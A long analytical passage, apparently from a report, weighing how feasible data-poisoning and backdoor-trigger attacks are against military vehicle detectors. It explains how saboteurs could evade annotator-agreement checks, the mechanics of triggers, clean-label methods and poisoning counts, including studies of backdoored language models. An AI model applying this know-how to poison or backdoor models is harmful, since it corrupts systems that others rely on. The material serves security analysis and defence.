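Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each labels 90% of vehicles as trucks, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. A low kappa can be a sign of a careless annotator or a confusing instruction. But kappa is meant for annotators who work independently, and two saboteurs who coordinated their false answers would raise it.

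An organiser who knows the correct labels for some images can also mix them in as hidden test items. This checks each annotator separately, so it works even if most of them are dishonest, provided the test items stay secret. The test items readily catch people who answer at random, but someone who falsifies only one label in 100 will probably get through 50 of them without falsifying any. An honest analyst with the 4.5% error rate from *cofga* would get about two of the 50 wrong, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of dishonesty.

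Expert review depends on the honesty and skill of a few people, and on how much of the data they check. An independent expert first checked a sample of the *cofga* data, and the paper's later version describes independent experts validating the data. If reviewers drew 500 images at random from the set that Jagielski and colleagues poisoned, they would expect to find two or three of the 126 false labels. They would probably correct these as ordinary mistakes and leave the rest in place. Reviewing labels does not help against clean-label poisoning. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of subtly altered images whose labels were correct.

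### Look-alike vehicles on both sides

Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank. An annotator who only has to label a tank "T-72" does not need to know whose it is, but labeling is harder when a model has to separate friendly vehicles from hostile ones, or one variant from another. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) describes eight T-72 targets in radar images as "almost indistinguishable". To tell such vehicles apart, annotators may have to rely on painted markings, the location or a unit's report, and the picture may contain none of these.

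An attacker needs far fewer false labels in such cases. By the formula above, if a vehicle's appearance makes it 95% likely to be hostile, the attacker would have to label more than 47% of the hostile vehicles "friendly" to change the model's answer. If the appearance makes it only 60% likely, 17% is enough. Voting also gives less protection when annotators disagree. If eleven honest annotators all agree, an attacker has to replace six of them to reverse the result, but if they split six to five, replacing one of the six is enough.

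Sabotage would also look like honest error. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) associates labels chosen uniformly at random with malicious annotators, and errors that favor particular wrong labels with honest confusion, such as mistaking a truck for a car in a blurred picture. But a competent saboteur would make the same mistakes as honest annotators, only more often and always in the same direction.

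An investigator could look for that imbalance, but would need many labels to detect it. Suppose an annotator labels 200 ambiguous tanks, and honest annotators would call half of them hostile. Chance alone would put an honest annotator's count of "hostile" labels between about 86 and 114 in 95% of cases. A saboteur who changed ten labels from "hostile" to "friendly" would have about 90, which is inside that range. Even a count of 70 might only mean that the annotator had learned to recognise tanks from one army's photographs. The second premise, that altered material survives selection and labelling, is therefore most plausible for ambiguous vehicles, and much less plausible for a tank labelled as a truck in a clear picture.

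Developers can avoid forcing a choice between labels when the right one is unclear. Penquitt and colleagues let annotators answer "can't solve" and kept the full distribution of answers as a soft label, such as 55% one class and 45% the other, instead of recording only the most common answer. A developer could also use the broader label "T-72" for any tank whose side can't be established from independent evidence, such as a unit's own records. Nobody could then swap "friendly" and "hostile" on those tanks, but the model would also learn less about telling the two sides apart.

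## Hidden triggers

Unlike plain mislabelling, a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. But to meet the fourth premise, the attacker also has to show the trigger to the sensor in the field.

### Why a model learns the trigger

Suppose a very simple model gives each vehicle a score and answers "tank" if the score is above zero:

score = 2 × turret − 4 × trigger − 1

Here "turret" is 1 if the vehicle has a turret, "trigger" is 1 if a certain painted mark is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. An unmarked tank scores 1 and an unmarked truck scores −1, so the model classifies both correctly. A tank with the mark scores −3, so the model classifies it as a truck.

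Testers who use only unmarked vehicles cannot discover the trigger, because the trigger term is zero in all their images. The model's outputs on those images would be the same whether the trigger's weight were −4, 0 or −400.

Training produces the −4 because the attacker has added pictures of marked tanks labelled "truck". Every picture that contains the mark has that label, so the mark predicts it perfectly. No clean picture contains the mark, so nothing in the clean data pushes the number back towards zero. In a real network, the mark is also easier to learn because it looks much the same each time, whereas tanks vary with angle, light and type.

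The general training objective adds a second sum to the one for an ordinary classifier:

Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ) + Σ L(F_Θ(T(xⱼ)), t)

The first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the altered ones, where T adds the trigger and t is the label the attacker wants. The model's owner carries out this minimisation without knowing that the second sum is there.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, put a weight λ on the second part to set the backdoor's importance relative to ordinary accuracy. An attacker who only supplies data cannot set λ directly. If each part is an average over its images, the weight is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the poisoning rate. This gives 0.43 at a rate of 30% and about 0.01 at 1%.

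Even a small weight on the poisoned images can be enough, because they need not conflict with the clean ones. A model can reach a low loss on both by learning that a turret means a tank unless the trigger mark is present. Plain mislabelling, by contrast, can give identical-looking tanks different labels, which the model can fit only by memorising individual pictures.

Gu and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2017 with *BadNets*, the study that put the yellow Post-it on the stop sign. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the origin of the field and credits it with showing that a visible patch on a few relabelled images could make the attack succeed almost every time while barely reducing accuracy on clean images. Later researchers blended triggers faintly into the whole picture, disguised them as reflections,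 or used a slight warping of the image as the trigger. Some trained a second network to create a different trigger for every image.

Backdoor attacks do not achieve near-perfect success in every set-up. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) compared a range of models and poisoning strategies and found that these choices can greatly change how well an attack works.

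### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can learn a similar shortcut from data that nobody has tampered with. In 2020, IARPA, the agency behind the Functional Map of the World dataset, began work on a backdoor research programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. It warns that an adversary could exploit a natural Trojan much like a planted one, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

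Military images offer many such shortcuts. If most of the hostile tanks in a training set carry the same painted letter, a model may learn to treat the letter as a sign of a hostile tank. The enemy could then paint it on worthless vehicles to attract fire, or remove it from real tanks. This would require no access to the training data, so the first three premises would not matter, but the enemy would still have to guess what the model had learned.

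*Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes a hypothetical planted Trojan, taken from the programme's summary, in which a particular insignia makes a model classify a combatant as a civilian. It would be hard to distinguish from a natural Trojan after the fact, because a red cross or a press marking might have the same effect on a model trained only on unpoisoned pictures.

### Four ways to fool a detector

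In 2022, Chan and colleagues extended backdoors from classifiers to object detectors with BadDet, a set of four attacks that differ in what the trigger does.

| Effect of the trigger | Military illustration |
|---|---|
| The detector invents an object | A panel on bare ground makes the detector report a tank there |
| It renames one object | A marked tank becomes a truck, but the tank beside it does not |
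| It renames every object in the image | One panel beside a road turns the whole column into trucks |
| It misses an object | The detector draws no box around a marked tank |

All four rely on false labels in the training images. A reviewer who looked at an altered image would find a box around nothing, a wrong class name or a missing box. The missing box is the easiest to overlook because honest annotators also leave out many boxes.

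The effects also harm the victim in different ways. An operator who looks at the picture can dismiss a falsely detected tank, but false reports still take up attention. They may also use computing power, which *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) identifies as a weak point of drones working in remote areas with scarce resources.

An attacker needs only one trigger to make a detector label every object in a scene as the same target class. Chan and colleagues put a 49-by-49-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 30% of the training images and changed the labels in those images to the target class. The attack success rate against the YOLOv3 detector was 75.7% on VOC2007, a set of everyday photographs, and 48.5% on the larger and more varied COCO.

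### Tests on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO repeated this attack on pictures of military vehicles. Large public datasets of such vehicles are scarce, so they assembled their own from online sources. Their dataset has 1,456 images containing 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks.

The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on versions of the training set with different shares of altered images. Each altered image had a colourful, slightly transparent patch in its top-left corner and false labels marking every object as a military truck. The images were 320 pixels wide, and the researchers tried nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels. They then tested each model on clean images and on images with the patch.

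The table gives the lowest and highest results across the nine patch sizes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100, and both missed objects and false reports lower it.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
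| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack therefore never produced a model that both responded reliably to the patch and stayed accurate on clean images. At the lowest poisoning rate the model stayed fairly accurate, but the patch worked at most one time in ten. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from YOLOv3 at the highest poisoning rate with the largest patch. That model's F1 score on clean images had fallen from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that anyone testing it on correctly labelled images would have noticed.

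Even the 52.2% may overstate what the patch did. When Liezenga and colleagues looked at clean images, they found that the models often misclassified objects as trucks just as frequently as on images with the patch, and sometimes more. The number that matters for a backdoor is the difference:

effect of the trigger = error rate with the trigger − error rate without it

In many of their tests, this difference was apparently close to zero or negative. The researchers conclude that the false labels, not the patch, seem to have caused the errors. They also note that success did not clearly depend on the patch's size, which would be strange if the models had learned to respond to the patch.

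Wrong labels alone should produce much the same pattern. If a model ignores the patch completely, its threshold for answering "tank" is 62.5% at a label error rate of 20%, as calculated earlier. The threshold rises to 71% at an error rate of 30%, 83% at 40% and 100% at 50%. The model's errors would therefore climb steeply between label error rates of 20% and 40% even without a patch.

Any of three differences may have helped the patch do better on everyday photographs. The military dataset was much smaller than COCO, and the military patch had a different pattern and was partly transparent. It was also in a corner, far from most of the objects whose labels the model had to associate with it, but distance alone cannot explain the gap because Chan and colleagues put their patch in the same place.

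Liezenga and colleagues describe military detectors as vulnerable to BadDet, and argue that even a success rate of 17.3% could cause problems in an operation. That is a fair claim about harm, since a detector that misclassifies one tank in six as a truck performs badly, but the experiment is weak evidence for a hidden trigger. It shows that somebody who can falsify a fifth or more of the labels can damage a model, and such damage is much easier to notice than a backdoor. The researchers also call current poisoning attacks on object detectors underdeveloped.

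The dataset limits how far the result applies, because most of its pictures show large vehicles photographed from the ground, whereas drones photograph small ones from above. The patches were added digitally in both training and testing, so the attack did not have to work in bad weather, at a distance or in poor light. A physical patch would probably have done worse, though an attacker with a better method might do better.

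A Swedish experiment produced a result more favourable to the attacker, but probably of a different kind. Seven researchers at FOI, the Swedish defence research institute, studied three ways of attacking military machine-learning systems. According to the Finnish trade outlet ETN, they altered training images so that a model misclassified some tanks as cars. The attack worked when the saboteur knew roughly what kind of system the victim was using. One of the researchers, Björn Pelzer, described the test to ETN.

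ETN describes the task as classification and does not mention a trigger or a poisoning rate. The FOI experiment therefore supports the general claim that poisoned pictures can make a model confuse tanks with cars. Like the Dutch experiment, it does not demonstrate a detector that works normally until a marked vehicle appears. The FOI researchers saw few signs that anyone was using the attacks they studied in practice, but they feared that this would change as the use of AI spreads.

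### Satellite and radar images

Backdoors have worked better on satellite images, but mainly in classifiers that give a whole scene one label, such as "airport" or "harbour".

Dräger and colleagues credit Brewer and colleagues with the first experiment of this type. Brewer and colleagues used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels as the trigger and tested it on a land-use dataset and a road-quality dataset. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending strongly on the classes targeted and on features common in satellite images. One plausible reason is that flat roofs can look like white squares from above, so a model trained on many correctly labeled roofs may learn to ignore the trigger.

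Dräger and colleagues then compared several triggers on two sets of overhead scenes. UC Merced has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, and AID has 10,000 images from Google Earth in 30 classes. They used half of each set for training and altered 30% of the training images. The false label was always the next class on the list, so no single class was the target. They counted any wrong answer on a triggered image as a success.

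That definition is generous because it also counts the model's ordinary mistakes. The table therefore compares errors on clean and triggered images for ResNet18, a common classifier.

| Trigger | UC Merced: errors without → with trigger | AID: errors without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training data) | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Patch, as in *BadNets* | 13.3% → 42.4% | 6.6% → 92.5% |
| White square, as in Brewer and colleagues | 16.3% → 45.1% | 6.9% → 93.6% |
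| Slight warping of the image | 17.3% → 21.3% | 23.2% → 23.9% |
| Second image blended in faintly | 6.2% → 88.8% | 6.4% → 97.6% |

The warping trigger failed in the same way as the patch in the Dutch experiment. On AID, the model made almost as many errors without the trigger as with it, so the false labels had damaged the model without creating a backdoor. The white square produced a backdoor on AID and a partial one on UC Merced, where the model had far fewer pictures to learn from.

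The blended trigger was the most effective on both datasets in this classifier and the hardest to see. Dräger and colleagues mixed the coarse light and dark areas of a second image, but not its fine detail, into each altered picture, so a person comparing it with the original might notice nothing.

Their other test used models that label every pixel, for instance as road, building or car. In aerial pictures of the German town of Vaihingen, the patch from *BadNets* led four such models to mislabel only 16% to 19% of the pixels, which may be little more than their normal error. The blended trigger led them to mislabel 85% to 86%. A small patch probably has little influence on distant pixels, while a pattern spread over the whole picture reaches all of them. Object detectors also judge separate regions of an image, so they too may resist small, distant patches.

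For an armed force, the difficulty with the blended trigger is the fourth premise, because nobody can lay a faint second image over several hectares of countryside. The attacker would have to add it to the digital picture after the satellite had taken it and before the model received it, which means breaking into the victim's systems or the provider's. An intruder with that much access could delete a tank from the picture without needing a trigger.

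The white square is a more realistic object. At UC Merced's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, its 25-pixel width corresponds to a sheet 7.5 metres wide. That is longer than the hull of a T-72 and about twice its width, but the sheet would fit on a warehouse roof or on the ground beside a parked column. In AID, where a pixel covers between half a metre and eight metres, the same 25 pixels would represent 12.5 to 200 metres. A real sheet has a fixed size, so it would match the trained trigger only in images of about the right resolution.

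Evidence from radar is more indirect. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) studies evasion, not poisoned training data, but one of its findings matters for backdoors. Maps of which pixels most influenced a radar target recogniser showed that it relied more on the background than on the target. Such a model can seem robust simply because changes to the target barely affect an answer based on the surroundings.

A radar image recogniser may already have a natural Trojan, a shortcut learned from the data without an attacker planting it. If the training images show each type of vehicle on its own patch of ground, the recogniser can learn to identify the vehicle from the ground and still score well on test images from the same collection. This also suggests that a radar trigger need not be on the vehicle, although the study did not test such a trigger. Paint would be a poor trigger because radar does not detect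 colour, which is also why it exposes painted decoys.

### Triggers with correct labels

All the successful backdoors above depend on false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker must use correct labels, so training does much less to make the model learn the trigger.

The size of the adjustment explains why. In a simple model of the kind described earlier, trained with the usual loss for two classes, each picture that contains the trigger changes the trigger's number in proportion to

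1 − p

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the picture's label. Take a marked tank with the false label "truck". The model is sure that it is a tank and gives "truck" a probability of only 0.01, so the adjustment is 0.99. Now take a marked truck with the correct label "truck". The model already gives that label 0.99, and the adjustment is 0.01. The false label teaches the trigger 99 times as strongly, because the correct label needs no further explanation.

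Clean-label attackers therefore try to make the object itself less informative. Abbasi and colleagues describe 2019 work by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, who altered images with adversarial perturbations or a generative model while keeping labels that a person would accept. If the alteration lowers the model's confidence in the truck label from 0.99 to 0.6, the adjustment rises from 0.01 to 0.4 and the trigger becomes a useful clue, even though the annotator still sees a truck.

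Altered pictures may survive a review of the labels, but the alterations must still work after the developer resizes, crops and compresses the pictures. The attack also depends on the developer selecting these pictures, and anyone picking the clearest samples is unlikely to choose a slightly degraded picture of a truck.

An enemy could also try a cruder method without digital editing. A unit could put the same distinctive panel on its trucks for several months. Opposing drones would film the trucks, annotators would correctly label them "truck", and the panel would become associated with trucks. The unit would then move the panels to its tanks. By the arithmetic above, the model would learn the association only weakly, since the trucks are recognisable without the panel. A tank with a panel also still looks like a tank, so the effect would be greatest for vehicles that are blurred or half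 hidden.

Most clean-label research concerns classifiers. Liezenga and colleagues think the stealthier methods would be much more dangerous than BadDet if someone adapted them to object detectors, because they need fewer altered images and are harder to spot by eye. Their own experiment did not include such an attack.

### Would the trigger survive in the field?

Physical triggers can work at close range. Wenger and colleagues tested them on face recognition in 2021, using a purpose-made collection of 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers wearing objects such as sunglasses and earrings. Several objects worked very well, but earrings did not, apparently because the models relied most on the centre of the face. Abbasi and colleagues, summarising this and related work, conclude that real objects can be highly effective triggers in many conditions, but that their effectiveness depends on placement,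 viewpoint and image quality.

The strongest evidence that physical triggers work on object detectors comes from *Dangerous Cloaking*, the 2022 study whose backdoor largely survived retraining. Its trigger was an ordinary T-shirt, and the poisoned detectors failed to report the person wearing it. The researchers filmed 19 videos in real scenes, varying movement, distance, angle and lighting. The attack success rate was at or near 100% in most of the videos while accuracy on clean images stayed normal, a combination the Dutch experiment did not achieve.

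However, a T-shirt covers much of its wearer's upper body. The equivalent on a tank would be a sheet over a large part of the hull, and the tank may be much further from the camera.

Distance matters because a trigger occupies fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. For example, a drone might film a marking one metre wide with a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. Many detectors shrink each frame before processing it, in this case to 640 pixels wide.

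| Distance | Width of the marking in the original frame | Width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 33 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 5.5 pixels |
| 500 m | 3.3 pixels | 1.1 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 1.7 pixels | 0.6 pixels |

At 50 metres the marking is about as wide as the smallest patch in the Dutch experiment, but at 500 metres it is a dot with no visible pattern. A zoom lens that enlarges the marking would help the attacker, as would a detector that examines the frame in sections without shrinking it. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels the marking is about three pixels wide, and in one with three-metre pixels it covers about a tenth of a pixel.

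An attacker could choose a larger and simpler trigger, such as a plain coloured tarpaulin, but a trigger has to be rare, and simple shapes are more common in ordinary scenes. If many clean training images contain tarpaulins of the same colour, their correct labels will weaken the link between the trigger and the output the attacker wants. Similar images in the test set may also expose the backdoor.

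The angle creates another problem. A flat marking on a roof looks full-sized from directly above. From a camera that sees it at an angle a above the horizontal, its apparent length shrinks to

apparent length = true length × sin(a)

A flat marking on top of a vehicle looks half as long from 30 degrees above the horizontal as it does from directly overhead, and about a sixth as long from 10 degrees. The trigger might therefore be clear to a reconnaissance drone high overhead but barely visible to an attack drone approaching close to the ground. A marking on the vehicle's side is harder to see from overhead. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used for evasion worked at many angles from a moving car, but they were on road signs, which, unlike tanks, are placed to face the approaching camera.

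Mud, snow, dust and camouflage netting can cover a marking or change its colour. Liezenga and colleagues made their patch slightly transparent, partly to imitate changes in light and objects in the way, but vehicles at the front face harsher conditions. They did not test whether a model trained on clean digital patches would respond to a printed one. An attacker could reduce the mismatch between the training images and the real marking by photographing the marking in many conditions, but would need to get all those photographs into the training set.

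Thermal cameras record heat radiation instead of visible colour, so a printed pattern at the same temperature as the armour around it may be almost invisible to them unless its surface radiates differently. A trigger learned from colour images is therefore unlikely to work at night on a thermal camera. To cover both, the attacker would have to poison both kinds of image with a trigger that shows up in each. This difference also helps defenders. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends combining predictions from several sensors and resolutions to reduce the risk from adversarial attacks in general.

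Video gives the defender repeated chances to identify a vehicle correctly. If a trigger worked in 52.2% of frames, the best Dutch result, and each frame were independent, the detector would misname the tank in all of ten frames only 0.15% of the time. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the true figure would lie between 0.15% and 52.2%. To hide a vehicle, an attacker needs the trigger to work almost continuously, as the T-shirt did, but a few frames may be enough to cause a false alarm.

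The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a colour camera at short range and for large markings in detailed satellite images. It is doubtful for small markings seen from far away, and for a single trigger meant to work on colour, thermal and radar sensors.

A marking large enough to survive these conditions is also large enough for people to notice. Annotators may wonder why the same panel keeps appearing in pictures with strange labels, and drone crews may see marked tanks on screen without a detection box. Once people notice the marking, they can remove the trigger's effect by adding correctly labelled images of marked vehicles to the training set, and each use of the trigger in battle gives them more images to work with.

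## How many poisoned images are needed

The third premise is that enough altered material survives to change the model. Most studies of backdoors in image models measure the amount needed as a share of the training data. Newer work on language models suggests that a roughly fixed number of examples is enough, however large the dataset is. The two estimates are similar for a set of about 1,500 images but differ by a factor of thousands for five million frames.

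### Share or number

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that attackers generally have to alter 1% to 10% of the images when a model learns from ordinary labels. Liezenga and colleagues altered 20% to 40%. It makes sense to measure plain mislabelling as a share of the dataset, because correct labels on similar vehicles counteract the false ones, and a bigger dataset contains more correct labels.

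The size of the dataset may not matter for a backdoor if no clean picture contains the trigger. In the simple tank-and-truck model described earlier, only pictures that show the trigger change the trigger's weight. If a developer passes through the whole dataset 100 times, the model processes 250 poisoned pictures a total of 25,000 times, whether there are a thousand clean pictures or five million. Size does matter if the developer instead fixes the total amount of training. If training stops after ten million pictures, including repeats, the 250 would appear about 1.7 million times with a set of 1,456 but only 500 times with a set of five million.

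Experiments confirm that the share of poisoned images alone does not predict success. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, poisoned 1% of training sets of different sizes and found no consistent trend. When Dräger and colleagues altered 30% of the images in two datasets of overhead scenes, about 315 images in one and 1,500 in the other, the patch worked far better in the second. Chan and colleagues, also at 30%, had less success on the larger of their two datasets. In these last two studies, the datasets also differed in content, so neither isolates the effect of size.

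### The 250 documents

The best-known evidence for a fixed number comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens (word fragments). A model that had learned the backdoor produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

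The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and in one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

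This result may not carry over to a vehicle detector. The text attack only had to make the model produce gibberish, and almost any random text would do. An attack on a detector would have to make it give one particular wrong answer about one object and still name the object beside it correctly. Abbasi and colleagues point out that detectors also have to reason about spatial context and objects at several scales. The text trigger was the same string every time, but a painted panel's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. Each document also gave the model at least 400 gibberish tokens to learn from, so 250 documents contained 100,000 or more examples of the wrong behaviour, while a picture of one marked tank contains a single false label.

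Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, but complex triggers apparently do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten strings that all had to be present. With nine strings, the model had not learned the rule after 10,000 samples in some training runs, and with ten, it had not in most runs.

### Pictures with captions

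Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, had already found a similar pattern in models that learn to match pictures with captions. They took three million captioned pictures from the web, put a small patch on 300 of them (0.01%) and gave them captions for the attacker's chosen object. The attack succeeded about half the time. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor stayed about equally strong in datasets ranging from 50,000 to three million pictures. With only 75, it was strong in datasets of up to a million pictures but weaker at two and three million. A fixed number of poisoned pictures therefore seems to work only above a minimum, which may rise slowly as the dataset grows.

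For this comparison, Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the model's outputs were for different pictures with the patch, because measuring attack success directly would have taken too much computation.

Huang and colleagues later achieved 100% success with the patch by poisoning 0.01% of the data, but used 0.1% for subtler triggers such as a blended image. They also found what seems to be an accidental backdoor in the same public dataset. It contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which make up about 0.03% of the total. They recovered a trigger pattern from a model trained on the dataset, and adding it to other pictures made the model give the cake answer 92% of the time.

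Studies of models that answer questions about pictures still report poisoning as a share of the data. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), backdoors took hold when 1% of the data was poisoned and failed completely at 0.1%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that did poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%. Neither result favours the view that the share of poisoned pictures matters rather than their number, because a smaller share of the same dataset is also a smaller number of pictures.

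Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive a position between the two views from a very simple model. Let π be the poisoned share and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it shifts the image data. To keep the same success rate at small shares, the attacker has to hold one of these products constant:

- π × α², if the model cannot learn new features
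- π × α⁴, if it can

Moving 250 poisoned images from a set of 1,456 to one of five million cuts their share by a factor of about 3,400. The attacker would then need a trigger 59 times as strong against the model with fixed features, but less than eight times as strong against the one that learns. Small image tests matched both formulas. Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned samples needed in language models. But if the trigger's strength is fixed, as it is for a given panel and camera, the formula still requires a fixed share of poisoned images. It therefore explains why dilution hinders the attacker less than expected, but not why dilution would have no effect.

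### Detectors need more

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, relabelled 1,779 of 118,287 pictures in COCO (1.5%). The relabelled pictures showed a person holding an umbrella overhead, making that arrangement the trigger. They report more than 97% success under difficult conditions, but the attack worked only above 0.9%, or about 1,065 pictures. Because this threshold comes from a single dataset, it could be either a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of pictures. If it is a share, a dataset of five million frames would need more than 45,000 poisoned ones.

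Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, doubt that poisoned data alone can plant a reliable backdoor in a detector. They retested the BadDet attack that makes a detector give a marked object the attacker's class, using three detectors trained on COCO. All three gave the attacker's class for more than 99% of marked objects, but they also reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of them, so an operator would have seen both. Existing attacks still sometimes failed at substantially higher poisoning rates. The team got much better results by changing the loss function, which someone who only supplies images cannot do.

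The third premise is therefore well supported for models that match pictures with captions, where a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough. It is much less certain for detectors, where an attacker would probably need more than 250.

### What changes the number

If the trigger resembles ordinary objects, the poisoned share of the dataset matters again. Suppose the trigger is a coloured tarpaulin and 0.1% of clean frames show a similar one beside correctly labelled vehicles. Five million clean frames would include 5,000 of these, or 20 for each of the attacker's 250 poisoned images. A set of 1,456 clean frames would include one or two.

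The patch's size and position also matter. In pictures 224 pixels wide, Carlini and Terzis found that a patch four pixels wide worked but one two pixels wide did not. With 75 poisoned pictures, their models learned a patch that always sat in the same corner, but not one in random positions. Above about 300 pictures, random positions worked better. The higher number is more relevant to a panel on a moving tank, which can appear anywhere in the frame. Attackers can also optimise the trigger pattern to make it easier to learn. In *TooBad* (2026), a study of models that generate images, an optimised trigger succeeded 68% of the time at a 0.2% poisoning rate, while earlier methods never succeeded.

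A clean-label attacker can alter only pictures that really show the target class, so the number of those pictures limits the attack. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two such attacks succeeded 48% and 2% of the time when they altered 10% of the target class, so the researchers raised the share to 50%. If trucks were the target class and appeared in a tenth of the images, altering half of the truck images would mean altering 250,000 in a set of five million, or 73 in a set of 1,456.

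Each poisoned image usually has more effect in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) examined attacks without a trigger and found that about 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the attacks' success in training from scratch, against about 90% in transfer learning, where a developer adapts an existing model. But the attacker needs to know which model the developer will adapt. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put 25 poisoned images into a fine-tuning set of 2,500, the best attack succeeded 85% of the time against a model the attacker knew and 8.5% against unfamiliar ones. The two clean-label backdoors in their benchmark never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

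Small models may be harder to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis's attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, worked only sometimes with five million, and worked consistently with 30 million. This could help protect the Ukrainian firms that run small models on drones, although the test did not involve object detectors.

Developers routinely flip and crop training images to add variety, a practice called augmentation. Augmentation cut the success rates of two attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. Both attacks relied on faint changes aimed at one particular picture. An attack using a large painted panel with a false label would probably lose less of its effect, since the panel is still recognisable after a flip.

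Counting every frame of a video can overestimate how many poisoned images an attacker has supplied. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, more than seven times the 250 needed. If the developer keeps one frame a second, 60 remain and the attacker needs five clips. If the developer also removes near-identical frames and five survive from each clip, the attacker needs 50 clips. Removing duplicates is less effective against separate pictures. Carlini and Terzis note that such filters are meant to tidy data and that slight changes defeat them.

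Later training on clean data weakens a backdoor without reliably removing it. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which concerns poisoned captions, further training on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs cut the success of one attack from 96% to 75%. A developer gets this benefit only if the later training leaves out the old frames, because each round that includes them teaches the backdoor again.

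### The arithmetic for three datasets

The table compares poisoning 30% of the images with poisoning a fixed 250, for datasets the size of TNO's collection of military vehicles, the weapons dataset that Abedin and colleagues compiled, and the Ukrainian ministry's archive. It also shows how many separate contributors an attacker would need if the developer limited how much each could supply.

| | 1,456 images | 27,386 images | 5,000,000 frames |
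|---|---|---|---|
| 30% share | 437 | 8,216 | 1,500,000 |
| Contributors, at most 10 images each | 44 | 822 | 150,000 |
| Contributors, at most 1% of the set each | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| 250 images, as a share | 17% | 0.9% | 0.005% |
| Contributors, at most 10 images each | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Contributors, at most 1% of the set each | 18 | 1 | 1 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of images poisoned, small sets built from social media are the most vulnerable, and the ministry's archive is almost impossible to poison. An attacker would have to control 22,500 of DELTA's 75,000 streams every day, assuming the ministry drew its frames from them at random and all streams were equally long.

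If the number of poisoned images needed is fixed, a larger dataset gives no extra protection. About four streams a day would be enough, and a single drone crew might supply them, though outsiders would still have to get into DELTA. The large web collection behind a pretrained model would then be the most exposed source, because anyone can reach it. Carlini and colleagues' $60 worth of expired domains would have supplied 160 times the number of images needed.

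Small social media sets remain vulnerable under both views, because a small group could post 250 or 437 pictures and nobody controls who posts. Selection makes this harder, since many posted images never enter the set. Abedin and colleagues kept only 8% of the images from their Twitter source. At that rate, an attacker would have to post more than 3,100 pictures to get 250 into the set, or more than 5,400 to get 437 in. Both counts also depend on false labels, which someone who only posts pictures does not control. If one picture in six showed the same odd panel, an annotator would have a good chance of noticing.

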